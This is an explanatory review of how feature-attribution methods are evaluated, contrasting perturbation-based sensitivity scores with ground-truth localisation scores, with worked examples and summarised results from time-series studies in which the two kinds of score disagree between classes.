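# Model sensitivity as a proxy for feature localisation in the evaluation of attributions

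## What do perturbation scores and localisation scores measure?

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of machine-learning models. A method takes a trained model and one input, and returns a number for each element of the input (such as a pixel, a word, a time step or an edge in a graph) that represents how much the element contributed to the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the result as a vector that divides credit and blame for the prediction among the features.

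Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers therefore have to evaluate attributions, and with real data they must do so without knowing which elements truly mattered. They usually use a perturbation score, which is calculated by altering the elements that the attribution ranks highest and measuring how much the model's output changes. This score measures model sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when given inputs are altered in a stated way. When the positions of the relevant features are known, researchers can instead use a localisation score, which compares the attribution with those positions directly. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur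 with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, observe that researchers who rely on perturbation scores know they are measuring sensitivity and implicitly treat it as a reasonable proxy for localisation accuracy. Whether that assumption holds depends first on what each score computes.

### Attributions and three ways to compute them

Suppose a series of 150 noisy readings contains a burst of a sine wave, which lasts 30 steps in one class of series and 60 in the other. Baer and colleagues generated data of this kind and trained networks to tell the classes apart. An attribution for one such series is another list of 150 numbers, which one can plot under the series to see where it peaks. For an image, the attribution is a heatmap. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) show a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a standard image classifier, also detected a cow. Their heatmap for "cow"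 highlights a black sheep, and they suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

The gradient method scores each input element by the partial derivative of the model's output with respect to that element, ∂f/∂xᵢ, at the given input. An element scores high when a tiny change to it would move the output a lot.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. For each input feature, the method averages the derivative of the model's output with respect to that feature along a straight line from a baseline input, often all zeros, to the actual input. It then multiplies the average by the feature's actual value minus its baseline value. The scores for all features add up to the model's output at the actual input minus its output at the baseline.

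Occlusion replaces one element or patch at a time with a neutral value and records how far the output falls, f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0). Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* by covering different parts of a photograph with a grey square and monitoring the classifier's output.

These methods can rank the same features differently without any of them being wrong. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where the investor has put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so x₂ ranks first, since an extra dollar there adds the most capital. Occlusion and integrated gradients, both with a zero baseline, give 105,000 and 10,000,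 so x₁ ranks first, since most of the final capital came from it. A score that grades one ranking above the other therefore favours either the question of where to put the next dollar or the question of where the capital came from.

### What an attribution can be right about

An attribution can correctly identify any of three different things: the features that distinguish the classes in the data, the features that this particular model uses, or the region that a person would mark.

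In photographs of cows, the features a person would point to, the features that distinguish the class in the data, and the features the model uses can all differ. A person will outline the animal. If most of the cows were photographed in fields, grass may distinguish cow pictures from other pictures about as well as the animal does. The model may use the animal, the grass, or some of each. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) cites earlier findings that strong image classifiers missed a cow on a beach and reported a herd of sheep in a lush, hilly landscape that contained none. For a classifier like that, a heatmap over the grass is correct about the model but looks wrong to a person, who would expect it to cover the cow even though that would misdescribe the model. Researchers call an attribution faithful when it reflects what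 the model uses, and plausible when it matches human judgement.

This is also why judging heatmaps by eye works badly. An odd-looking map can come from an odd model or a bad attribution, and Ancona and colleagues point out that people tend to favour explanations close to what they expect, even when other methods may reflect the network better.

With synthetic data, an experimenter can decide which features distinguish the classes, but still has to establish which ones the model uses. The experimenter puts a class-distinguishing pattern, the planted feature, at a known place in each input and leaves everything else as noise. In *xaitimesynth*, a paper on a software package for generating planted time series, Baer (2026) sets out the common assumption that if the planted feature is the only thing that separates the classes and the model is accurate, the model probably relies on it. The assumption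 fails if the generating process leaves some other trace that the model can use, such as a difference in overall signal statistics between the classes. A model may also use only part of a pattern, as Arras and colleagues note about objects in images.

### Perturbation scores

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed deletion and insertion, two of the best-known perturbation scores, to grade heatmaps without human annotations. They argued that a heatmap scored against a box drawn around a car gets no credit for showing that the classifier was using the road.

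Deletion removes pixels from highest to lowest attribution (most-relevant-first order) and plots the predicted class's probability against the fraction of pixels removed. The score is the area under this curve. A lower score is better because a sharp early drop in probability leaves little area. Insertion adds pixels to an empty canvas in the same order, so a larger area is better.

Removing a pixel means replacing it with another value, and the choice of value matters. Petsiuk and colleagues considered zero, a constant grey and a blurred copy of the image, among other options, and found drawbacks in each. If pixels inserted onto a plain canvas form an oval, the classifier may label the image a balloon. They therefore insert pixels onto a blurred version of the image, which avoids sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer a small blurred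 patch from its surroundings, so its output barely changes. The two scores thus use different replacement values even though they come from the same paper. Time series have no obvious neutral value. *TimeREISE* (2022) starts its insertion test from a series of mean values and computes the area from classification accuracy, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues use the probability of one class.

The degradation score combines two removal orders. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Restricting the Flow*, and Baer and colleagues write it for a time series as

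DS = (1/m) Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ), summed over i = 1 to m,

where Mᵢ is the model's confidence after i removals in most-relevant-first order, Lᵢ is its confidence after i removals in least-relevant-first order (from the lowest attribution upwards), and m is the number of removals. The score runs from −1 to 1. Zero means that on average the two orders do equal damage, which is what a random ranking should give, and a negative score means that taking away the supposedly irrelevant elements hurts more.

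Schulz and colleagues, who credit the argument to Ancona and co-authors, give a reason for also removing the least relevant patches first. Neural networks react to subtle changes in their input, so an attribution can do well under most-relevant-first removal just by finding patches whose alteration disrupts the network, whether or not those patches hold anything meaningful. Least-relevant-first removal favours attributions that preserve the part of the input that suffices for the prediction.

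The details vary between papers that use the same name for the score. Schulz and colleagues removed square tiles of 8 or 14 pixels a side. They rescaled the outputs so that 1 stands for average performance on intact images and 0 for the mean output on fully degraded ones, then took the whole area between the two average curves. Baer and colleagues removed single time steps, used unscaled probabilities, and stopped once they had removed as many steps as the planted feature contains. They tried replacing values with zero and with Gaussian noise. Because they had already standardised their series, zero was also the mean.

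Which attribution scores better can depend on how many pixels are removed. Ancona and colleagues took an image of a handwritten zero and removed pixels one at a time, once in the order given by occlusion and once in the order given by integrated gradients. At first, removing the pixels chosen by occlusion reduced the model's output more. After about 20 pixels, the order given by integrated gradients reduced it more. They attribute this to occlusion testing each pixel alone, whereas integrated gradients better captures the combined effect of many pixels. Blacking out many white pixels together changes the output a lot, even though blacking out just one of them changes it little.

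They proposed Sensitivity-n to examine this systematically. An attribution satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n input elements,

Σ Rᵢ (over i in S) = f(x) − f(x with S set to zero),

where Rᵢ is the attribution of element i. In words, the attributions of any n elements must add up to the change in output that follows from removing those n together. Occlusion of single elements satisfies this for n = 1 by construction. Integrated gradients satisfies it when n covers the whole input. No method that Ancona and colleagues examined satisfies it for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per element leaves no room to record interactions between elements. In practice they therefore report a correlation. They draw 100 random subsets of size n, compute the Pearson correlation between the summed attributions and the change in output, average it over about a thousand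 inputs, and repeat for values of n from one element up to about 80% of the input.

The unit of removal also matters. When Schulz and colleagues masked photographs pixel by pixel, every method's correlation was below 0.1 and the methods were hard to tell apart. With tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, the correlations reached about 0.3. Occlusion with tiles of the same size correlated perfectly for small n, as expected, because its attributions already record the drop in output per tile.

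For text, researchers more often report comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the top-ranked words, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain. Sarpong and Commey list both as perturbation tests of faithfulness.

The word "sensitivity" has other uses in this literature that are easy to confuse with model sensitivity. One is an axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues, which requires that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and the model's predictions for them differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients violate this axiom. If a function rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat, the gradient on the flat part is zero even though the output there differs from the output at the baseline.

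"Sensitivity" can also describe how stable the attribution itself is. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats "robustness" and "sensitivity" as two names for how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The usual test, max-sensitivity, measures the largest change in the attribution over all inputs within a small radius of the original. Model sensitivity concerns the model's output and has neither of these meanings. An attribution that was the same for every input would be perfectly stable but would explain nothing.

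In geoscience, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) adds another use of "sensitivity", reserving the word for what gradients estimate, in units of output per unit of input. It uses "attribution" for contributions, in units of output. In its example, Y = sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at the point (0, 0), the derivative is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, while sin(X₁) contributes 0 to the output and cos(X₂) contributes 1.

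### Localisation scores

A perturbation score is computed from the attribution and the model, while a localisation score is computed from the attribution and a ground-truth mask, which marks each input element as relevant or not. The formula for a localisation score does not include the model, so two very different models would get the same score if their attributions were identical.

What a localisation score measures depends on where the mask came from. A mask of a planted feature records what distinguishes the classes in the data, while boxes that annotators drew around objects record what people would mark. Arras and colleagues took an approach between these two. They rendered scenes of geometric objects on a plain grey surface and asked a question-answering network questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", so that the scene description supplies the exact pixels of the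 one object that matters. For harder questions that involve comparisons or counting, they found no unique way to decide which objects are relevant, so they made three masks per question under different assumptions.

The pointing game is the crudest of the scores. Zhang and colleagues (2016) used it in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. An attribution scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the mask, and the score is hits divided by hits plus misses. This is a weak test on ordinary photographs because, as Arras and colleagues note, always pointing at the centre of the image already does well.

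Arras and colleagues introduced two finer scores. Relevance mass accuracy is the sum of the attribution values inside the mask divided by the sum over the whole input. Relevance rank accuracy uses only the order of the values. For a mask with K elements, it is the fraction of the K highest-ranked elements that fall inside the mask. Unlike older overlap measures, neither score requires the attribution to trace the outline of the object.

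A few pixels with extreme values can dominate the sum in mass accuracy. Schulz and colleagues tried an equivalent score with bounding boxes and dropped it for this reason, since on one network it ranked plain gradients above every other method they tested. They instead reported a ratio that works like rank accuracy, and used only images whose box covered less than a third of the picture. Mass accuracy also assumes that no attribution is negative, so a researcher first has to decide how to handle negative values and colour channels. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of pooling the channels and reported the best one for each method and score, which favours the methods.

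The area under the precision-recall curve, AUC-PR, treats the problem as retrieval. One lowers a threshold through the attribution values and at each level computes precision, the share of the selected elements that lie in the mask, and recall, the share of the mask selected so far. The area under precision plotted against recall is 1 for an attribution that ranks every relevant element above every irrelevant one. For a random ranking it is about equal to the prevalence, the fraction of the input that the mask covers. A series whose planted feature fills 40% of the steps would thus start at 0.4 and one with 20% at 0.2, before any attribution had done any work. Baer and colleagues wanted to compare such series, so they corrected for it:

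AUC-PR′ = (AUC-PR − prevalence) / (1 − prevalence).

A score of 0 now means no better than chance, 1 is perfect, and negative scores are worse than chance. The other localisation scores have the same problem. For example, a random ranking gets an average rank accuracy of 0.4 if the mask covers 40% of the input. Papers often report these scores without a correction.

### All the scores on eight time steps

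An eight-step series shows how perturbation scores and localisation scores behave when they agree. Its values are 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, and the planted feature occupies steps 3 to 5. The model's output, which we can read as its confidence, is (x₃ + x₄ + x₅)/6, so it is 1 for the intact series. Perturbing a step sets its value to zero.

Attribution A gives 1/3 to each of steps 3, 4 and 5 and 0 to the rest. Occlusion and integrated gradients both return these values for this model, and the plain gradient, at 1/6 per step, produces the same ranking. Attribution B ranks the steps 3, 7, 8, 4, 5, 1, 2, 6, from highest to lowest. For scores that need values as well as ranks, B's values fall by one per rank, from 8 for step 3 to 1 for step 6.

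For the degradation score, we remove three steps in each order, as many as were planted. Under A, most-relevant-first removal takes out steps 3, 4 and 5, and the confidence falls to 2/3, 1/3 and then 0. Least-relevant-first removal takes out only steps that were already zero, so the confidence stays at 1. The gaps are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the score is their mean, 2/3. Under B, most-relevant-first removal takes out step 3, which lowers the confidence to 2/3, and then steps 7 and 8, which have no effect. Least-relevant-first removal takes out steps 6, 2 and 1, which also have no effect. All three gaps are 1/3, so the score is 1/3.

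Rank accuracy is the fraction of each ranking's top three steps that lie in the window. It is 1 for A and 1/3 for B, which has only one of its top three there. For AUC-PR, the planted steps are at ranks 1, 4 and 5 in B, where precision is 1, 1/2 and 3/5. The average of these precisions, a common stepwise version of the area, is 0.70, and correcting for the prevalence of 3/8 gives 0.52.

| Score | Better | A | B |
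|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation score, three removals | higher | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Deletion, area under the curve | lower | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Insertion, area under the curve | higher | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Sensitivity-n, correlation (any n below 8) | higher | 1 | 0.39 |
| Pointing game | hit | hit | hit |
| Relevance mass accuracy | higher | 1 | 0.47 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | higher | 1 | 0.33 |
| AUC-PR with prevalence correction | higher | 1 | 0.52 |

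Every score puts A ahead except the pointing game, which ties them because both rank step 3 first. The scores are not comparable across rows. Rank accuracy can reach 1, but the highest degradation score any ranking can reach on this series with three removals is 0.67, because no single step accounts for more than a third of the output. The degradation score also depends on the number of removals. Removing all eight steps lowers A's score to 0.63 and B's to 0.29.

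The agreement arises because this model's output depends only on the three planted steps, and equally on each, and because the series is already zero wherever the pattern is absent. None of these conditions is guaranteed for a trained classifier.

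## Why expect a perturbation score to track localisation?

Perturbation scores were introduced to find which parts of an image a classifier relied on, with no claim that they measured localisation. They were interpreted that way later, as perturbation became the usual test for attributions without ground truth. This interpretation depends on several assumptions about the model, the data and the method of removal. Under those assumptions, the ranking with the best score is provably also perfectly localised.

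### From pixel flipping to the standard test

Early pixel flipping worked on images whose pixels were either black or white. Researchers inverted the pixels that a heatmap ranked highest and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. At each step they filled the next most relevant block of 9 by 9 pixels with random values. They stopped after 100 blocks, about 16% of the image, and summarised the damage as the area over the perturbation curve:

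AOPC = (1/(L+1)) Σ (f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), summed over k = 0 to L and averaged over images,

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements in most-relevant-first order and L is the total number of replacements. A larger area is better.

They compared three kinds of heatmap on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network so that the pixel scores add up to that output, had the largest area on all three. On one dataset, gradient heatmaps did worse than a random ranking.

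Samek and colleagues counted a region as highly relevant if replacing its contents in arbitrary ways lowers the prediction score. Under that definition relevance is sensitivity, so the perturbation score is not a proxy for anything else. They warned that "a heatmap is not a segmentation mask". In their example, a handwritten 3 differs from an 8 partly because it has no stroke on the left, so the blank pixels there are evidence for a 3. They added that the evidence for a class need not be localised at all.

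In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used perturbation to check heatmaps and bounding boxes to study the classifier. The heatmaps were for a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image classifier that summarises many local patches in one long vector. They first compared the heatmaps with random orderings in a perturbation test. They then divided the average relevance outside the bounding box by the average inside it. They took a high ratio to mean that the classifier used a lot of context, and did not count it against the heatmap. For pictures of boats, most of the relevance lay on the water.

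Perturbation tests then spread to other kinds of data. For text, *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) reports that most quantitative tests of faithfulness perturb the input. Researchers measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and also count how often the predicted label flips after they delete top-ranked words. For time series, *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to Schlegel and co-authors, who measured how a classifier's accuracy changed under four replacement strategies. In their later study of planted features, Baer and colleagues call perturbation the "de facto standard" where ground truth is missing.

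In applied work, sensitivity is easily confused with location. *Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation* describes a pixel-flipping test on 70 chest X-rays that showed an elongated aorta. It presents the test both as a measure of how sensitive predictions are to individual pixels and as a source of insight into which regions of the image are important. Treating a measure of sensitivity as a measure of location requires the assumption, identified by Baer and colleagues, that sensitivity is "a reasonable proxy for feature localization accuracy".

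### The assumption as an argument

The earlier paper by Baer and colleagues gives the usual justification for perturbation scores, which is that altering important features should change the output in proportion to their importance. This connects an attribution to the model, but not to a planted feature. Getting from a good perturbation score to good localisation takes five premises:

1. The model relies on the planted feature and on nothing outside it.
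2. The model relies on every element of the planted feature.
3. Removing an element deletes the information it carried and adds none.
4. The effects of separate removals add up, so removing an element lowers the output by the same amount whichever others are already gone.
5. Scores are comparable across the inputs, methods or groups under comparison, so a difference in score reflects a difference between attributions.

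If premises 1 and 2 hold, the ground-truth mask accurately shows what the model uses. When everything outside the planted feature is noise, high accuracy supports premise 1, but it gives much weaker support for premise 2. Baer and colleagues point out that a network may recognise a pattern from sparse markers, such as the points where a level changes, so much of the mask would cover steps the network ignores. The same problem arises with photographs. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, show a picture of an albatross in which integrated gradients ranks the eye and beak highest. If the classifier needs only those, a mask of the whole bird overstates what it uses.

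Premises 3 and 4 are about what a fall in output means. Premise 3 depends on the replacement value. If a classifier has learned to associate zeros with one class, replacing an important feature of that class with zeros may even strengthen the prediction. Premise 4 excludes interactions between features. For example, if a model needs only one of two cues, its output doesn't fall until both are removed.

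Premise 5 covers everything other than the attribution that can affect the score. Samek and colleagues found that their heatmaps' lead over a random ranking was much smaller on photographs of scenes than on photographs of objects. They explain that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so even a random ranking soon selects some of it. The smaller lead does not necessarily mean that the heatmaps were worse. They also found that AOPC tracked a network's accuracy during training, so the score depends on the quality of the model as well as the heatmap.

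### What follows if the premises hold

Suppose premises 1 to 4 hold exactly for one input with N elements, K of them inside the mask. Removing element i lowers the output by a fixed amount cᵢ, which is positive inside the mask and zero outside it. An element removed at position p lowers the output at that step and at every later one up to L, so its effect enters the AOPC sum L + 1 − p times. For one input,

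(L + 1) · AOPC = Σ wₚ c₍ₚ₎, summed over positions p,

where c₍ₚ₎ is the effect of the element at position p, and the weight wₚ is L + 1 − p up to position L and zero after that.

If L is at least K, the order with the best score must start with the whole mask. In any other order, some element outside the mask occupies a position p among the first K, and some mask element i comes later, at position q. Swapping the two changes the sum by (wₚ − w_q)cᵢ, which is positive because the weights fall with every position up to L, so the swap improves the order.

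The same result holds for the degradation score, because the swap also moves a mask element further from the end of the ranking and therefore cannot increase the damage from least-relevant-first removal.

Hama and colleagues show that for an additive model the best order sorts the elements by the size of their effects. They extend this to any increasing function of an additive model, such as logistic regression. Sorting by size gives the lowest possible sum at every step, which also gives the lowest value of any increasing function of that sum. The extension is useful because a class probability flattens out near 0 and 1, so its changes rarely add up even when changes in the log-odds do.

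When elements interact, sorting them by attribution can fail to give the best area. Hama and colleagues show this for Shapley values, which average the change an element makes over all possible orders of adding the elements.

If all mask elements have the same effect c and removal continues to the last element, the perturbation score is a localisation score. The sum then depends only on how many elements come after each mask element. Apart from constants, it is the number of pairs of one mask element and one outside element in which the mask element ranks higher. The fraction of such pairs is the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a ranking separates two groups.

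When the steps in a feature affect the model's confidence unequally, two perfectly localised rankings can get different scores. This example uses the earlier eight-step series, with the planted feature at steps 3 to 5, but the model now relies mostly on step 3. Setting steps 3, 4 and 5 to zero lowers the confidence by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. The table compares three rankings after three removals. In each, the three lowest-ranked steps lie outside the mask, so least-relevant-first removal leaves the confidence at 1.

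| Ranking | Confidence after 1, 2 and 3 removals | Degradation score | Relevance rank accuracy | AUC-PR with prevalence correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: 3, 4, 5, 1, 2, 6, 7, 8 | 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| D: 5, 4, 3, 1, 2, 6, 7, 8 | 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| E: 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

C and D both localise the feature perfectly, but C scores far higher. E also scores higher than D, despite having only one planted step among its top three. Premises 1 to 4 all hold here. D's low score is fair as a measure of faithfulness, because D ranks the step that carries 60% of the output below one that carries 10%. The mask only records which steps belong to the feature, so it cannot capture this difference.

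The proof therefore shows only that a ranking with the highest attainable score is perfectly localised. Of two rankings with lower scores, the higher-scoring one may be the worse localised. Researchers also don't usually know the highest attainable score. If effects were exactly additive, they could easily find it by removing each element alone and sorting the elements by the drop each removal causes. This procedure is occlusion, so occlusion would get the highest score on every benchmark. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values would tie with it, because in an additive model all three return the same numbers when they use the same baseline. In practice the methods differ. Hama and colleagues tested models of house prices in Bangalore and of particle-physics data from CERN, and found that Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best overall, with integrated gradients close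 behind. This suggests that interactions mattered in those models.

### Three versions of the proxy claim

A researcher can rely on the proxy to choose between two attributions of the same input. Researchers can also average the scores over a test set to rank attribution methods, as benchmarks usually do, or average one method's scores within groups of inputs, such as classes, and conclude that the method works better for one group than for another. Evidence for or against one of these three uses does not settle whether the others are justified.

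A score can be poor at judging single inputs and still rank methods well. Suppose one method localises slightly better than another on every input, but the perturbation score picks the better attribution only 55% of the time. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, averaging over 300 inputs will put the methods in the right order more than 98% of the time. Averaging does not remove errors that consistently favour one method, for example because its rankings suit the replacement value.

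Success on easy comparisons is also weak evidence about hard ones. Zhao and Aletras measured diagnosticity, the fraction of cases in which a score rates a real attribution higher than a random one for the same text. Comprehensiveness reached 0.39 and sufficiency 0.35, while random choice would give 0.5 if there were no ties. Their own versions of the two scores, which mask part of each word's vector in proportion to its attribution, reached 0.53 and 0.46. But even perfect diagnosticity would not show that a score can rank two real attribution methods. In the same experiments, the attribution method DeepLIFT ranked best under their version of comprehensiveness and near the bottom under the original.

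Comparisons between groups depend most on premise 5. When two methods explain the same inputs to the same model, any tendency of the model to react strongly to certain inputs affects both. Two classes contain different inputs, so this tendency may affect their scores differently. Suppose method A has localisation scores of 0.4 in class 0 and 0.8 in class 1, and method B has 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose also that their degradation scores are 0.7 and 0.3 for A, and 0.5 and 0.1 for B. The degradation score then ranks the methods correctly within each class but ranks the classes in the wrong order for both methods. A researcher who checked only one of these comparisons would therefore misjudge the proxy.

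A single average can also hide a difference between classes. Baer and colleagues give the example of a method that scores 1 on one class and 0 on the other, for a mean of 0.5.

### The case for using perturbation anyway

The main practical advantage of perturbation scores is that they need no labels. Samek and colleagues explained the label that the classifier predicted, so they did not need the correct one. Two configurations of their test took about 36 hours on a workstation for 5,040 images, with no annotators. Sarpong and Commey likewise see an advantage in insertion and deletion relying entirely on the model. Researchers can therefore also run the test on the data the model will face in use, which contains no planted features.

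Perturbation also tests the trained model. In the boat pictures, perturbing the water gives direct evidence of whether the classifier relies on it, which a box drawn around the boat cannot give. Sarpong and Commey note that an attribution can match an annotator's box perfectly while the model relies on something outside it.

It is reasonable to expect the two scores to agree where the premises nearly hold. Baer and colleagues designed their planted series to be simple in this way. They put each feature at a random position so that the network could not use position as a shortcut, and they drew the replacement noise from the same distribution as the background so that a removed step would resemble the ordinary steps around it. They expected attributions that found the feature to also do well under perturbation. Sensitivity should be a good proxy for localisation on data like these if it is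 one anywhere.

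## What happened when both scores were applied to time series with planted features?

In June 2025, Baer and colleagues applied both kinds of score to time series with planted features and found that the scores often disagreed about which class had the better attributions. Four months earlier, they had found that the degradation score on real data could be high for one class and close to zero for the other. They could not tell from the real data whether the attributions for the second class were poor or the test had failed to detect good ones.

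### Gaps between classes in real data

In the earlier study, Baer and colleagues trained two standard time-series networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each of four datasets from a public archive. FordA, FordB and Wafer have two classes each, and ElectricDevices has seven. They explained the predictions with gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and Gradient SHAP (which uses gradients to approximate Shapley values).

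They took 300 test series per class and altered 2% of the steps in each series at a time, in both removal orders, until half the steps were altered. They tried six replacement strategies: zero, Gaussian noise with the series' own mean and spread, uniform noise across its range, a running average of the latest steps, the original value with its sign flipped, and the series maximum minus the original value. They also tried nine constants from −2 to 2. The archive's series have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so −2 is two standard deviations below the mean.

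*Perturbation Effect*, by Simic, Sabol and Veas, had presented evidence that the most common perturbation test gives misleading results on time series. Comparing two removal orders was already a precaution against this problem. The second order corrects for replacements that change the prediction regardless of their position, but not for replacements that affect one class more than another.

Occlusion, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP usually had the highest scores when averaged over classes, while plain gradients often scored below zero. These averages hid large differences between classes. The table shows the degradation scores for occlusion on InceptionTime. For each mean, Baer and colleagues also list a class-adjusted score, which is the mean minus half the gap between the two classes. The class values in the table are calculated from these two numbers.

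| Dataset | Replacement | Mean | Higher-scoring class | Lower-scoring class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | zero | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| FordA | Gaussian noise | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| FordB | zero | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| FordB | Gaussian noise | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Wafer | zero | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Wafer | Gaussian noise | −0.20 | 0.01 | −0.42 |

On FordA, one class accounts for the entire mean. On Wafer, replacing values with Gaussian noise instead of zero turns a good mean into a bad one, although the network and the attributions are the same. On ElectricDevices with zero replacement, the mean score is 0.27, and any two of the seven classes differ by 0.21 on average. That average may hide larger gaps between some pairs.

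Baer and colleagues suggest that the replacement value can count as evidence for a class. As more steps become zero, a series approaches a flat line, which the network must still assign to a class. If it assigns the flat line to class 0, its confidence in class 0 stays high whichever steps are removed first, so both removal curves are flat and the degradation score is about zero even for a perfect attribution. Its confidence in class 1 drops sharply, and the order of removal determines how soon, so a good attribution gets a high score. The FordB results fit this account. For occlusion on InceptionTime, the class 0 scores cluster around zero under all six strategies, while the class 1 scores vary widely.

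The replacement constants give more direct evidence. On Wafer, again with occlusion on InceptionTime, changing only the constant from −1.5 to 1 raises the average for the lower-scoring class from −0.42 to 0.06. On FordA and FordB, the best constant was often 0.5, and negative constants tended to push the lower-scoring class below zero.

The same mechanism might explain an older result that Baer and colleagues cite. Schlegel and a co-author tried 16 replacement strategies and found that, on most datasets, no strategy changed the predicted label of more than about 60% of the series. If there are two equally common classes and the predicted label never changes for series in one of them, it can change for at most half of all series.

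Baer and colleagues inferred this cause from the pattern of scores and present it as a hypothesis. They also report that the strategies with the best average scores often had the widest class gaps. This is partly arithmetic. When one class scores zero, the gap is exactly twice the mean, so any strategy that raises the mean also widens the gap.

### The planted series

For the controlled study, Baer and colleagues generated each 150-step series by adding a pattern to Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The pattern occupies a window of L steps and has amplitude A. It takes one of four shapes:

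- A level shift adds A to every step in the window.
- A pulse is a bell curve that peaks at A, with a standard deviation of L/6 steps.
- A sine wave of amplitude A repeats every 10 steps.
- A trend climbs in a straight line from 0 to A.

Both classes contain the same shape. In four of the datasets, its amplitude A is 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1, and it lasts 60 steps in both. In the other four, it lasts 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1, and A = 2 in both. Class 0 therefore always has the weaker or shorter version of the shape, which affects how the degradation scores are interpreted.

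Each dataset had 1,000 series for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing, split evenly between the classes. ResNet and InceptionTime reached at least 90% test accuracy on every dataset, except that InceptionTime reached only 72% on pulses of different amplitude. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/300, as expected if each came from a single trained network, so the results probably come from 16 networks.

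Baer and colleagues explained all the test predictions with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. They measured localisation accuracy with AUC-PR′ and calculated the degradation score separately for zero and Gaussian replacement.

### Which class scored higher

AUC-PR′ was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. The next table averages the values in the paper's appendix over both networks and all three attribution methods. It also averages the degradation score over both replacements, and leaves out the two datasets with level shifts, where both scores were low.

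| Pattern | Classes differ in | AUC-PR′, class 0 | AUC-PR′, class 1 | Degradation score, class 0 | Degradation score, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | amplitude | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Sine | amplitude | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Trend | amplitude | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Pulse | length | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Sine | length | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Trend | length | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

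The two scores point to different classes in five of the eight datasets, so the reversal is less widespread than the counts of seven and six suggest. Baer and colleagues report that the scores agreed on both level-shift datasets, and the table shows that they also agreed on pulses of different length.

That is still a poor result for the proxy on data this simple. For pulses of different amplitude, the attributions for class 1 overlap the planted window better, yet their degradation score is slightly negative, which means that removing the steps ranked highest did slightly less damage than removing those ranked lowest.

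### The reversal depends on the network

Splitting the same values by network changes the picture. This table again covers the pulse, sine and trend datasets.

| Network | Score | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | AUC-PR′ | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| ResNet | Degradation score, zero | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| ResNet | Degradation score, Gaussian | 0.35 | −0.04 |
| InceptionTime | AUC-PR′ | 0.30 | 0.54 |
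| InceptionTime | Degradation score, zero | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| InceptionTime | Degradation score, Gaussian | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The reversal is strong for ResNet. Six datasets and three attribution methods give 18 comparisons between the classes. Class 0 has the higher degradation score in all 18 with Gaussian replacement and in 14 with zero replacement. A separate ResNet was trained on each dataset, so one unlucky training run cannot explain this.

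For InceptionTime with zero replacement, class 1 has the higher degradation score in 13 of the 18 comparisons. With only integrated gradients and occlusion, it has the higher score in 10 of 12, which agrees with the localisation results. With Gaussian replacement, the class averages are almost equal. The reversal in the pooled averages therefore comes from ResNet, where the gap between the classes runs in the opposite direction and is much wider than for InceptionTime.

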